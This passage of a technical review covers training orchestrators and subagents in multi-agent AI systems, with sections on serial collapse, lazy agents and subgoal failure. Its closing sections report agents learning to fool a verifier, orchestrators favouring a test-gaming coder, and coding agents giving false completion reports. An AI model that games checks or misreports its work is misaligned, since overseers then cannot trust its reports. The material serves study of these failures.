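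The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. It is there to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator goes back to doing everything itself, one step after another, although it could delegate. Moonshot calls this a local optimum, meaning a habit that small changes don't improve on even though a very different approach would do better. That seems plausible: an orchestrator that delegates clumsily will often do worse than one that doesn't delegate at all, so without some extra encouragement it may give up before it becomes any good at it. (Serial collapse is one form of a wider problem, in which one level ends up doing nearly all the work.)

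But a reward for creating subagents is easy to exploit. The orchestrator can create dozens of them without dividing the task in any useful way, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". The term $r_{\text{finish}}$ therefore rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator could presumably still do well on both terms by assigning many trivial subtasks. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so only the task reward counts by the end.

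Moonshot also limits the length of each attempt in a way that favours parallel work. It counts *critical steps*:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i n_{t,i}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of critical steps in an attempt with $T$ stages. In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $m_t$ steps, usually one, and subagent $i$ takes $n_{t,i}$. Of the subagents in a stage, only the slowest counts toward $C$. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage has 41 critical steps out of 63 in total. Adding a fourth subagent for a side issue does not reduce the critical count. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 20 steps each reduces it to 21.

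The training tasks, such as searching many independent sources or reading a large set of documents, would be hard for a single agent to finish within its limits. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel. The model's accuracy and the number of subagents it ran at once rose gradually during training.

### What the swarm gained

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 60.6%. Much of that gap comes from the single agent running out of context. When Moonshot let the single agent clear its history each time the history grew too long, the agent scored 74.9%, which cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent scored 72.7%.

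The speed gains were larger. On WideSearch, the swarm was 3 times as fast as a single agent at reaching a score of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%. The technical report gives these as savings in execution time, while Kimi's launch announcement gives the same range as savings in critical steps that translate into time. The two measures aren't quite the same, since some steps take longer than others.

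*SwarmBench* (2026), an independent benchmark that puts different models in charge of subagents, measured how many subagents each model ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes the savings to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, for example by avoiding repeated jobs and needless waiting. It didn't test whether the early reward for creating subagents made Kimi K2.5 tend to create too many.

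Moonshot's main comparisons are between a swarm and a single agent. They show that an orchestrator can learn to use frozen subagents, but not whether freezing the subagents was better than training them, because they don't include a swarm whose subagents also learned.

### Puppeteer and E3-Orch

Two smaller projects also trained an orchestrator over frozen agents, but with rewards that discourage unnecessary work. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Puppeteer, an orchestrator that chooses which agent acts at each step. The agents differ in their underlying model, their tools, and their style of reasoning, such as criticising or summarising. Puppeteer's reward is the quality of the result minus a penalty for computation.

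With a pool of large models, training raised Puppeteer's average score from 0.689 to 0.773, and Puppeteer learned to stop sooner and call fewer agents. In one example, it began with two agents talking to each other and ended with a single agent doing all the reasoning. Dang and colleagues count this as more efficient, though Moonshot might have called it serial collapse. Which description is right depends on whether the second agent was contributing anything, and we can't tell that from the number of agents alone.

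Zhang notes that Puppeteer's agents never improve, so its gains are limited by what they can already do. The results only partly fit this. With a mixed pool of small models, the average score barely rose as the orchestrator learned, from 0.627 to 0.632. But when every agent ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 0.507 to 0.615, so an orchestrator can apparently learn to get much better results even from weak agents.

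The orchestrator in Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), *E3-Orch*, writes a plan for one intermediate goal at a time and assigns each part to an agent. These subagents are frozen language models, which don't give the same answer every time, so a good plan can fail through bad luck. During training, the system goes back to an earlier decision, tries alternatives from the same point, and lets each one run to the end. A decision gets credit according to how often the attempts that followed it succeeded. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary independent attempts instead, the average score on two research benchmarks fell from 14.2 to 10.0.

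Freezing the subagents stops them from changing over time, but the orchestrator still has to learn from results that vary by chance. HIRO's frozen worker was easier to learn from because it always chose the same action in the same situation.

### Training several agents together

Some of the instability that Moonshot wanted to avoid has a cause that designers can remove. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained small teams of agents with GRPO, an algorithm that makes several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group average:

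$$A^i = \frac{R^i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R^i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards across the whole group. If $A^i$ is positive, training makes everything the agents wrote in that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

This causes trouble when some agents act mainly in failed attempts. Suppose that eight of ten attempts succeed, so $\mu$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.4. A search agent acts twice in each failed attempt and once in only one of the successful attempts. Its four outputs in the failures each get −2, and its one output in the success gets +0.5. The average is −1.5, so training strongly discourages nearly everything the search agent wrote, whether or not it was good.

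Feng and colleagues show that the typical squared size of the updates for agent $k$ grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over that agent's own outputs. For the search agent in the example this is 3.25. Their remedy is to compare each agent with its own average, which brings the ratio down to 1. The search agent's good output then gets +2 and its bad ones −0.5, and these cancel out on average.

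The experiments tested teams on mathematics and on answering questions by searching, with agents that either shared one model or had separate ones. The worst failure came with three separate 7-billion-parameter models on the search questions. Under ordinary GRPO, the team learned to stop calling its search agent, and its average score was 28.0%. With the remedy it scored 43.8%, slightly above the 42.1% of a single agent trained on the same questions. In the other seven setups the remedy added between about 1 and 4.5 points, so joint training with GRPO does not always fail this badly.

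The instability came from judging unlike agents by one average, not from the stale data that HIRO corrects for, since the attempts were all fresh. The result still weakens the case for freezing agents, because a small change to the calculation stabilised training while every agent kept learning. But these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and worked in teams of two or three, whereas Moonshot was training a trillion-parameter model to run as many as 100 subagents.

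The remedy also doesn't resolve Moonshot's other worry, since every agent in an attempt still earns the same reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also trains a main agent and its subagents together, on research tasks, but divides credit according to how much each subagent's report contributed to the result.

A designer can instead freeze the upper level. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes s3, a system that trains a search subagent for a frozen main model. The subagent's reward is the main model's accuracy with the documents the subagent found, minus the main model's accuracy with documents from an ordinary search. This avoids the problem of a manager learning from a worker that keeps changing, and the subagent learns which documents help this particular model.

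### Does HIRO's warning apply to skilled subagents?

HIRO did worse on the hard tasks when its worker was frozen, but Moonshot, Dang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all got good results with frozen subagents. The most likely explanation is that these subagents started with more of the skills they needed. HIRO's worker had only practised moving towards random goals, while a language model can already search, read, write and program when it becomes a subagent.

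A language-model subagent can adjust without any change to its weights. If it has to work on a program with unusual conventions, the orchestrator can explain them in the instruction, or the subagent can read the documentation. HIRO's worker had no comparable way to take in new information about its surroundings, and it could get better at pushing blocks only through training.

The warning still applies when the subagents lack a skill. Liu and colleagues trained their orchestrator with frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as its subagents, and the system scored 20.5% on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools. A single agent using OpenAI's stronger GPT-5-mini, without an orchestrator, scored 29.1%. Good planning couldn't make up for subagents that were weak at the work. A developer then has to train the subagents or use better ones.

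An experiment would settle the matter if it started with the same subagents and either froze them or trained them along with the orchestrator. None of these papers reports one. The comparison in *Planner Matters!* comes closest, but the two roles that trained together also shared their weights. Any guess about frozen specialists in, say, an unfamiliar laboratory procedure would therefore have to rest on the ant experiments.

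### When a developer replaces the subagent's model

In deployed systems, a subagent usually changes all at once, when a new model comes out and the developer switches the subagent to it. In the notation of Ruan and colleagues, only $M$, the model, changes. The orchestrator keeps its prompts, its descriptions of what each subagent is good at, and any habits it acquired in training.

Those prompts and habits can go stale just as HIRO's records do, even when the new model is better. Suppose the old subagent tended to stop searching early, so the developer had the orchestrator ask for thirty sources whenever it needed ten. A more thorough model will find all thirty, at three times the cost, and return a report in which the important ones are hard to find. Like "move 4", the order made sense only because the worker used to fall short.

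Liu and colleagues come closest to testing such a replacement. After training their orchestrator with the Qwen subagents, they replaced these with GPT-5-mini and did not train the orchestrator again. They did the same with other trained orchestrators, including one called MasRouter, and also ran methods whose orchestrators had no such training, including MAS-Zero. These are the scores on the household tasks of ALFWorld and on GAIA:

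| Orchestrator | ALFWorld, Qwen subagents | ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini subagents | GAIA, Qwen subagents | GAIA, GPT-5-mini subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-Zero (not trained) | 58.2% | 90.2% | 11.5% | 33.5% |
| MasRouter (trained) | 63.1% | 88.9% | 15.1% | 31.2% |
| E3-Orch (trained) | 70.2% | 95.1% | 20.5% | 45.7% |

Every method improved with the much stronger subagents, as one would expect, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that the orchestrators' habits still suited them. The comparison with MAS-Zero is more informative. MasRouter beat MAS-Zero on both benchmarks with the subagents it had trained with, but fell behind on both after they were replaced. E3-Orch stayed ahead of MAS-Zero. The advantage an orchestrator gains from training with one set of subagents can therefore either persist or disappear when they are replaced.

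The difference may arise because E3-Orch chooses among its subagents by reading a short profile of each one's abilities, cost and tools. In a further test, Liu and colleagues added a third subagent or put more detail about abilities into the profiles. E3-Orch improved, while MasRouter lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points. An orchestrator that relies on written profiles can respond to changes in them, but somebody has to keep them up to date.

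Kimi K2.5's subagents also changed. For efficiency, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small subagents and later switched to larger ones. In its tests, the subagents were apparently built on the finished model rather than the earlier copies used in training. The final system worked well, but Moonshot gives no separate results for either change.

A new model can also change whether delegation is worthwhile at all. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on programming tasks, including a hard one called atlas, in which the agent has to rebuild a database tool. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent passed 47% of the hidden tests and a team passed 77%. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent already passed 88%, and subagents added only 2 points. An orchestrator prompt written for the older model, with advice to delegate tasks of this kind,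 would now mostly add cost. (The orchestrator and the subagents changed together in this study, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new subagents.)

None of these studies replaced the subagents in a product already in use while keeping the orchestrator the same, so it is unknown how often such replacements cause drift. A developer can check a particular case by running the unchanged orchestrator on a set of past tasks with the old subagent and then with the new one. A run with no subagents would also be useful, since the new model may hardly need them on a task like atlas.

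## When one level ends up doing nearly all the work

A developer who finds that a new model hardly needs its subagents can remove them. Training can lead to a similar result without anyone choosing it. The system still has two levels, but one of them does nearly all the work.

### How option-critic collapses

In HIRO, the designer decides what a goal is and how long the manager keeps it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) leaves nearly all such decisions to training. The designer chooses the number of skills (called options), and the system learns from the task reward alone what each skill does, when it stops, and which one the upper level should pick next.

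This can work well. In a maze of four rooms, the skills became more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the program that doorways matter. In *Seaquest*, a system with two skills used one to go up and the other to go down.

But Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that skills learned this way tend towards one of two trivial solutions. Either a single skill runs the whole task and the upper level has nothing to decide, or the upper level switches skills at every step and no skill lasts long enough to matter. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that both outcomes reduce the system to ordinary single-level reinforcement learning.

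The task reward doesn't prevent one level from doing nearly all the work. The best possible policy never requires a hierarchy, as Klissarov and colleagues note, so a system that has collapsed into one level can still earn the maximum reward.

The rule for learning when to stop also pushes towards constant switching. Each time the agent reaches a new state $s$ while running skill $\omega$, the rule looks at

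$$A(s,\omega) = Q(s,\omega) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,\omega)$ is the expected return from continuing with the skill and $V(s)$ is the expected return from letting the upper level choose again. If $A$ is negative, training makes the skill more likely to stop in that state, and if $A$ is positive, less likely.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, point out that $A$ can never be positive if $V$ is the value of the best available skill, as it is in the version they study. Suppose two skills are worth 0.80 and 0.78 in some state. If the worse one is running, $A$ is −0.02, so that skill becomes more likely to stop in that state. If the better one is running, $A$ is zero and nothing changes. Training can therefore make skills shorter but never longer.

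The opposite collapse, in which only one skill gets used, probably has a different cause. A skill that does slightly better early on gets chosen more often, so it gets more training and its advantage grows.

### A cost for switching

Designers usually respond with a *regulariser*, an extra term in the training objective that favours the solutions they want. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to $A$. In the example, the result is +0.01 for the better skill, which becomes less likely to stop, and −0.01 for the worse one, which still becomes more likely to stop. A margin of 0.03 would make both values positive, so the agent would tend to continue with the worse skill.

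*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) justifies such a margin as a *deliberation cost*. Choosing a skill takes computation, so the agent receives a small penalty each time it switches. With a penalty of 0.02, the agent loses about 0.002 per step if a skill lasts ten steps, but the full 0.02 if it lasts only one.

Without this cost, skills in the Atari experiments soon stopped after every step. With it, skills in the maze game *Amidar* lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had a choice of direction. In one version of the method, a cost of 0.02 raised the score on *Hero* from 2,625 to 20,100 and on *Asterix* from 1,950 to 5,400. Raising the cost to 0.03 lowered the scores to 13,490 and 3,000.

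The right cost depends on the size of the rewards, so designers have to tune it for each task. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) shows that learning the cost from the return doesn't work. The cost only subtracts from the return, so training reduces it to zero.

They instead set the cost by how much better the current skill is than the best alternative. Here is how their method compares with earlier ones in the four-room maze, where every method always reached the goal:

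| Method | Steps to the goal | Steps per skill |
|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Cost that falls the longer a skill lasts | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Cost based on the best alternative | 19.1 | 3.0 |

Making skills last longer is evidently not enough to make them useful, since the method with the longest-lasting skills took by far the longest routes. It switched skill only about once per attempt, so in discouraging skills that end too soon, it came close to using a single skill for the whole attempt, which is the other kind of collapse.

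Other researchers gave the stopping rule a different training objective. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains skills to stop where the outcome is predictable, and *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) trains them to stop where the available skills differ most from one another.

### When more skills only provide backups

A collapsed system can still improve as designers add skills, which makes the collapse hard to notice. Liu and Jing forced option-critic to choose a new skill at every step, so no skill could last. In a version of the four-room maze, going from one skill to eight cut the expected number of steps to the goal from 963 to 122. The improvement was almost the same when the system learned when to stop each skill, with the number falling from 963 to 117.

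They trace the benefit of adding skills to a defect in the skills themselves. With the original settings, a skill commits to the first action that looks good in a given state and almost never tries another. In one version of the maze, the typical skill had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states. Adding skills didn't make any of them better, but the extra skills acted as backups, so the proportion of states in which every skill was wrong fell from 59% to 4%.

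A single skill trained with some random exploration needed only 36.5 steps. A better score from more skills is therefore weak evidence that the skills divide the work. The same applies to teams of language models, where an extra agent may help simply by making another attempt.

### ReMA and the reasoner that stopped contributing

The closest finding about language models comes from *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system that solves mathematics problems. It divides the work between a planner, called the meta-thinking agent, and a reasoner that carries out the planner's instructions. In the multi-turn version, one model plays both roles, with a different system prompt for each. Both roles learn from whether the final answer is correct.

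Wan and colleagues already saw signs of collapse. In a separate experiment with a single exchange, the planner could break the problem into parts, rewrite it, or choose "empty", which left the reasoner to solve it directly. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon chose "empty" almost every time, apparently because this avoided penalties for badly formatted output. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to choose based on the problem's difficulty. In experiments with several turns, the model produced empty replies or long repetitions under some settings.

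Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in more detail in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* and named it the "lazy agent" issue. In one example, the task is to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner left its turn blank, the planner declared the work finished, and the reasoner then gave 2,520 as the answer. In other cases the reasoner only summarised or copied what the planner had written.

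To measure how much each role contributed, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a step affected the step after it:

1. Take a step written by either role.
2. Block the model's attention to that step, so that the model can't draw on it when predicting what comes next.
3. Compare the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block, using KL divergence.

A blank reply scores low because there is nothing to block. A copy should also score low, because the model can still read the original. However, the measure doesn't show whether a step was good, since a misleading step can have a large influence and a careful check that ends in "this is correct" might have very little.

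Before training, both roles had substantial influence. Over the course of ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Zhang and colleagues also report scores on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% |
| After ReMA training | 74.4% |
| ReMA with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
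| Dr. MAMR, the remedy they propose | 78.4% |

(The label on the last row is an inference. The main results give Dr. MAMR a score of 78.6%, and no other method comes close to 78.4%.)

The corrective prompt instructed the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, and the reasoner never to send a blank reply. The prompt narrowed the gap in influence but did not close it.

The influence measurements are better evidence of collapse than the scores. The first three scores differ by only three or six problems out of 500, so they are weak evidence that laziness made the answers worse. Wan and colleagues also report 75.0% for a single untrained model and 74.4% for a ReMA system with two separate models and one exchange. If Zhang and colleagues reused those figures, the scores don't belong to the system whose influence they measured.

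### Averaging over turns

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of the training objective. ReMA divides the learning signal from each attempt by the number of turns $T$, so that long attempts don't dominate training. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise produce, the actual update is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}$$

Suppose that two attempts begin the same way and both reach the correct answer, one in 2 turns and the other in 6. If $Z_t$ has size 1 in both, each turn of the short attempt gets an update of 1/2 and each turn of the long one gets 1/6. The long attempt would need a per-turn signal three times as strong to count equally. Their theorem states this generally:

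$$\frac{\lVert g_t^{\text{short}}\rVert}{\lVert g_t^{\text{long}}\rVert} = \frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the size of $Z_t$ in the long attempt divided by its size in the short one. A reasoner that leaves its turns blank tends to bring the conversation to an end sooner. In the first 20 steps of training, attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

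The theorem does not explain the laziness on its own, because it divides by the number of turns for failures as well as successes. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises a short failure less than a long one, but under their formula the short failure gets the larger update and so the larger penalty. If short and long attempts each succeed half the time, with success counting as +1 and failure as −1, the updates average zero for both, and averaging over turns gives neither length an advantage. Explaining the laziness requires a further condition, such as failures running longer than successes.

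Removing the averaging reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Dr. MAMR therefore also rewards steps that influence the next step, and rewards the reasoner for discarding its earlier work when this helps. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 52.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 47.9% with the averaging restored and 45.3% without the reward for influence. These scores measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how much each change reduced laziness.

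Zhang and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, using a separate model to score every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They suspect that the agents had learned to exploit the scorer. Agents could exploit a reward for influence too, since an agent can influence the next step by writing something distracting.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2% across seven sets of mathematics problems before training, 52.0% with ReMA, 55.1% when trained as a single agent, and 58.4% with Dr. MAMR. Having two roles can apparently help if both contribute. But four of ReMA's seven scores match those Wan and colleagues published after training on different problems, so part of Dr. MAMR's lead over ReMA may come from its training data.

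### What the two kinds of collapse have in common

Option-critic and ReMA both reward the joint result, regardless of which level produced it. If one level can do the whole job, the reward doesn't encourage the other to contribute, and a small pressure can decide which level takes over. In option-critic, that pressure comes from the stopping rule. In the 1-billion-parameter planner it seems to have been the formatting penalty, and in the multi-turn version of ReMA it may have been the averaging. These pressures are specific to particular training methods, and designers can remove them one at a time, but another could have the same effect as long as the levels share credit.

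Zhang's survey of orchestration similarly treats the "lazy agent" in older research on teams of learning agents as the direct counterpart of a subagent that contributes almost nothing but still gets equal credit. Other examples are the team that Feng and colleagues trained, which learned to stop calling its search agent, and the serial collapse that Moonshot tried to prevent in Kimi K2.5.

One level is more likely to end up doing nearly all the work among language-model agents than in HIRO, where the manager and worker can't do each other's jobs. ReMA's planner and reasoner are the same model and see the same problem, and either could solve it alone. A subagent is harder to replace if it reads documents the orchestrator hasn't seen, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem. It still arose in Feng and colleagues' team, whose search agent had access to information the other agents lacked.

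Freezing the subagents prevents them from learning to do less work, but the orchestrator can still learn not to use them, or to use them without relying on their output.

### What collapse means for oversight

Developers may describe a system as having a separate planner or checker, and people may trust it more for that reason. After a collapse, the description still matches the prompts and the diagram but not how the system works. In the "ELLIPSE" example, the record shows two agents and one agreed answer, but only one of them had worked on the problem, so the other's agreement was no evidence that the answer was right.

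A blank reply is easy to notice, but a person skimming the record could easily mistake a fluent restatement of the planner's argument for a second opinion. If the planner stops contributing instead, people who read the plans to find out what the system is about to do will learn very little from them.

ReMA's reasoner solved problems rather than checking them, so applying the result to checkers is an extrapolation. But a checker that shares the reward for the final answer is in a similar position, because if the planner is usually right, the checker can earn nearly all of the available reward by approving everything. Rewarding it separately for finding real errors would remove that incentive. Zhang's survey adds that when a checker is a language model from the same family as the model in training, the two can drift together until the checker's verdicts carry no information.

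Developers can test for collapse without access to a model's attention weights. They can insert a deliberate error into the planner's message and see whether the other agent catches it, or replace one agent's messages with blanks and see whether the final answers get worse. If an agent's messages make no difference in either test, it isn't providing a check, even if it was prompted to.

### Systems without training for delegation

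Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that training caused the laziness, because both roles had substantial influence beforehand. A system that uses only prompts has no process that would gradually reward one agent for doing less.

One agent's work can still be wasted in such a system. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, some correct answers never reached the final response, and in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft task, an agent checked the inventory needlessly. These failures come from dividing or summarizing the work poorly, so a developer can correct them by changing the prompts or using fewer agents. Prompting helped less with ReMA, where training had already taught the reasoner to leave the work to the planner.

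## Completing the assigned subtask without serving the task

A subagent can work hard on its assignment and still not help with the task. Suppose a warehouse owner pays a contractor to get the smoke alarms working, and counts an alarm as working if its green light is on. The light shows only that the alarm has power. The contractor fits new batteries everywhere, tests no sensors and collects the full fee. The owner judged the work by a measure that left out part of the purpose, and the contractor worked only to satisfy that measure.

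A subtask can also fail to serve the task, even when it is measured well, because the subgoal is wrong or out of reach. Perfect alarms won't help much if the main danger is a blocked fire exit, and the subgoal is out of reach if half the alarms are behind a locked door. The warehouse is unsafe in all of these cases, so the owner may not be able to tell them apart. But a better test of the alarms would only solve the problem with the green lights. The owner would have to give a different order to deal with the blocked exit, and someone would need to get a key to the locked door, or at least tell the owner about it.

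### A reward for direction but not distance

FuN's intrinsic reward, which depends only on direction, has a gap like the one in the green-light test. For a movement $m$ and a goal $g$, the cosine is

$$d_{\cos}(m, g) = \frac{m \cdot g}{\lVert m\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $m \cdot g$ is the dot product and the double bars stand for length. Take a space with two dimensions and the goal $(1, 0)$. A movement of $(0.1, 0)$ scores $0.1/0.1 = 1$, and a movement of $(10, 0)$ scores $10/10 = 1$. The length cancels out. A movement of $(10, 1)$ covers a hundred times as much ground in the ordered direction as the first one, but scores slightly less, about 0.995, because it is a little off course.

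Vezhnevets and colleagues deliberately left distance out. They reasoned that a worker can shift the situation in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary location, and that the same direction, such as "up for air", is useful in many places. FuN's worker also receives the task reward, which gives it a reason to do more than make small movements in the given direction.

They also trained a worker on the intrinsic reward alone, as Dayan and Hinton had recommended. It did worse than the full version of FuN, and they concluded that the worker benefits from experiencing the task reward. The test doesn't show why. The task reward might make up for the distance missing from the intrinsic reward, compensate for bad directions from the manager, or give the worker something to learn from while the goals still mean little. A small weight on following directions isn't always best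 either, since scores on the games *Gravitar* and *Amidar* tended to rise with that weight.

HIRO gives a hint that distance matters. Its worker never sees the task reward, and the system did far worse when Nachum and colleagues rewarded direction instead of distance, which left the worker no reason to get anywhere. (Other parts borrowed from FuN also hurt HIRO, so this is only a hint.)

*SCOPE* (2025) is closer to a test of badly chosen subgoals. It trains a hierarchical agent for text environments with subgoals from a language model. The researchers deliberately mismatched the subgoals with what happens in the environment, to varying degrees. Performance dropped rapidly as the mismatch grew, and mismatched subgoals did more harm than vague ones. The agent also stopped achieving the subgoals, so the experiment probably combines the effects of wrong subgoals and unreachable ones.

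### Goals the worker cannot reach

Early in training, a worker can't meet any of its goals. If the manager sets the goal "two metres east" and no task reward follows, east may be the wrong direction or the robot may have fallen over, and the manager's reward is the same in both cases.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by giving the manager a share in the worker's success. Their method, CHER, trains the manager to maximise

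$$\eta'_m = \eta_m + \lambda\,\eta_w$$

where $\eta_m$ is the expected return from the task, $\eta_w$ is the worker's expected return from its intrinsic reward, and $\lambda$ is a small weight, between 0.005 and 0.02 in the main experiments. Suppose two goals both lead to a task return of 0, but the worker gets close to one of them, for a return of −2, and nowhere near the other, for −40. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the manager's totals are −0.02 and −0.40, so it learns to prefer the goal that the worker can nearly reach.

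CHER trains the manager this way by letting a gradient run from the worker's return back through the goal. FuN blocks this kind of gradient. In CHER, the goal still has a definite meaning because the worker earns its reward for meeting it.

In the apple-collecting task Ant Gather, CHER reached a return of 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same system without the extra term. In a motorway traffic simulation, the scores were 4,546 and 3,852. CHER's automated cars learned to leave gaps that stopped waves of congestion from spreading, while the ordinary hierarchy did no better than having humans drive every car. In the ant maze, CHER made little difference when the target was straight ahead but learned faster when the target was harder to reach.

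Too much cooperation harms training. As Kreidieh and colleagues raised the cooperation weight $\lambda$, the system learned more slowly at first, and with still larger values training slowed or stopped. The largest weights didn't significantly increase the worker's own returns, so the cause may not be the expected one, that the manager set trivial goals such as "stay where you are". It's also unclear how much of CHER's success came from more reachable goals, because the method also made the worker's behaviour change less during training, which itself helps the manager.

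Moonshot's temporary reward for finished subtasks in Kimi K2.5 gave the orchestrator a similar incentive to assign work that its subagents could complete.

### The wrong song and the blocked page

An orchestrator also has to tell whether a poor result came from a bad instruction or an impossible one. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) studied this with questions that ask for several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. In the single-agent version, the agent could search the web itself. In the delegated version, the orchestrator had no web access and had to send each item to a subagent, which returned only its final answer.

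The single agent and the delegated version both got 77% right on average on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, the single agent got 75% and the delegated version 66%. The four models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

Some errors came from badly chosen subgoals. One question asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, apparently without mentioning that it was a book. The GPT-5 orchestrator told its subagent to find the year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, so checking its work against its instruction would have found no error. When GPT-5 had to delegate questions about new books and specified what kind of work the title was, it was right only 6% of the time, compared with 63% when it worked as a single agent. The single agent wrote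 its own searches and could see when the results contradicted its guess.

Other subagents couldn't open the pages they needed. In one case, a subagent failed to open a World Bank page and didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. On items where a website refused access, the single agent still got about 73% right, compared with 54% for the delegated version. (These weren't always the same items, so the comparison is rough.)

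Stojanovska and colleagues then told the subagents to report any page they couldn't open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44%, still far below its 89% as a single agent. Accuracy with gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64%. Evidently, telling the higher level what the lower level can't do is not enough by itself. CHER's manager learned through training how to respond to such information, whereas a prompted orchestrator has to work out a response during the task.

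### When a subgoal takes over

A sensible subgoal can interfere with the overall task if an agent pursues it for too long. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) says that *goal drift* appears when "a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task goal". In one of its examples, an agent has to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. The agent's first search, about a film, identifies her, but it runs three more searches about the same film instead of moving on.

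Their other example is a verifier, an agent that checks answers. It keeps rejecting answers that already meet the user's request, and the repeated revisions can turn a success into a failure. If a verifier's only goal is to let no wrong answer through, rejecting an answer never counts against it. The opposite failure is a checker that approves everything because it shares the reward for the final answer.

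As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose a steering agent that watches the other agents with the overall goal in view and steps in when they get stuck. They train only this agent, by going back to intermediate points in earlier attempts, trying several interventions at each, and comparing the final results with the result without intervention. On seven sets of questions, the trained steering agent raised a single agent's performance by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task on average. In a system with five roles, it added 5.34 points.

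The steering agent therefore reintroduces the task reward, somewhat as FuN does for its worker. But the steering agent can see what the other agents are doing, which many orchestrators can't.

### Gaming the check

Reinforcement learning against an automatic check can teach a language-model agent to pass the check instead of doing the work. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports training an agent with the benchmark's own verifier as the reward. The agent learned to add text that made the verifier accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the answers solved this particular problem.

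A frozen subagent can't learn such tricks while working, but an orchestrator can still favour a subagent that already has them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), orchestrators assigned programming tasks to one of four coders, based on the coders' previous submissions and their record on tests that they could pass by cheating. One coder habitually gamed tests. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced it with a clean version under the same name. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than the clean one. If a system sends more work to whichever subagent does best on a faulty measure, selection can have much the same effect as a reward, even if no agent's weights change.

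### False reports of completion

Often the only measure of whether a subtask was completed is the subagent's own report, and writing "done" takes much less work than completing it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Of a separate set of claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success.

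One of those agents had to repair a database that was missing tables. It added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. But the code discarded every instruction to create a table, because each one began with a comment. The tables were still missing, and the user found out only by restarting the program and getting the same errors.

An agent can reach a correct conclusion but give a false account of its work. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports an experiment in which all 122 verdicts from coding agents were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts. An orchestrator that checked only the verdicts would have missed those errors.

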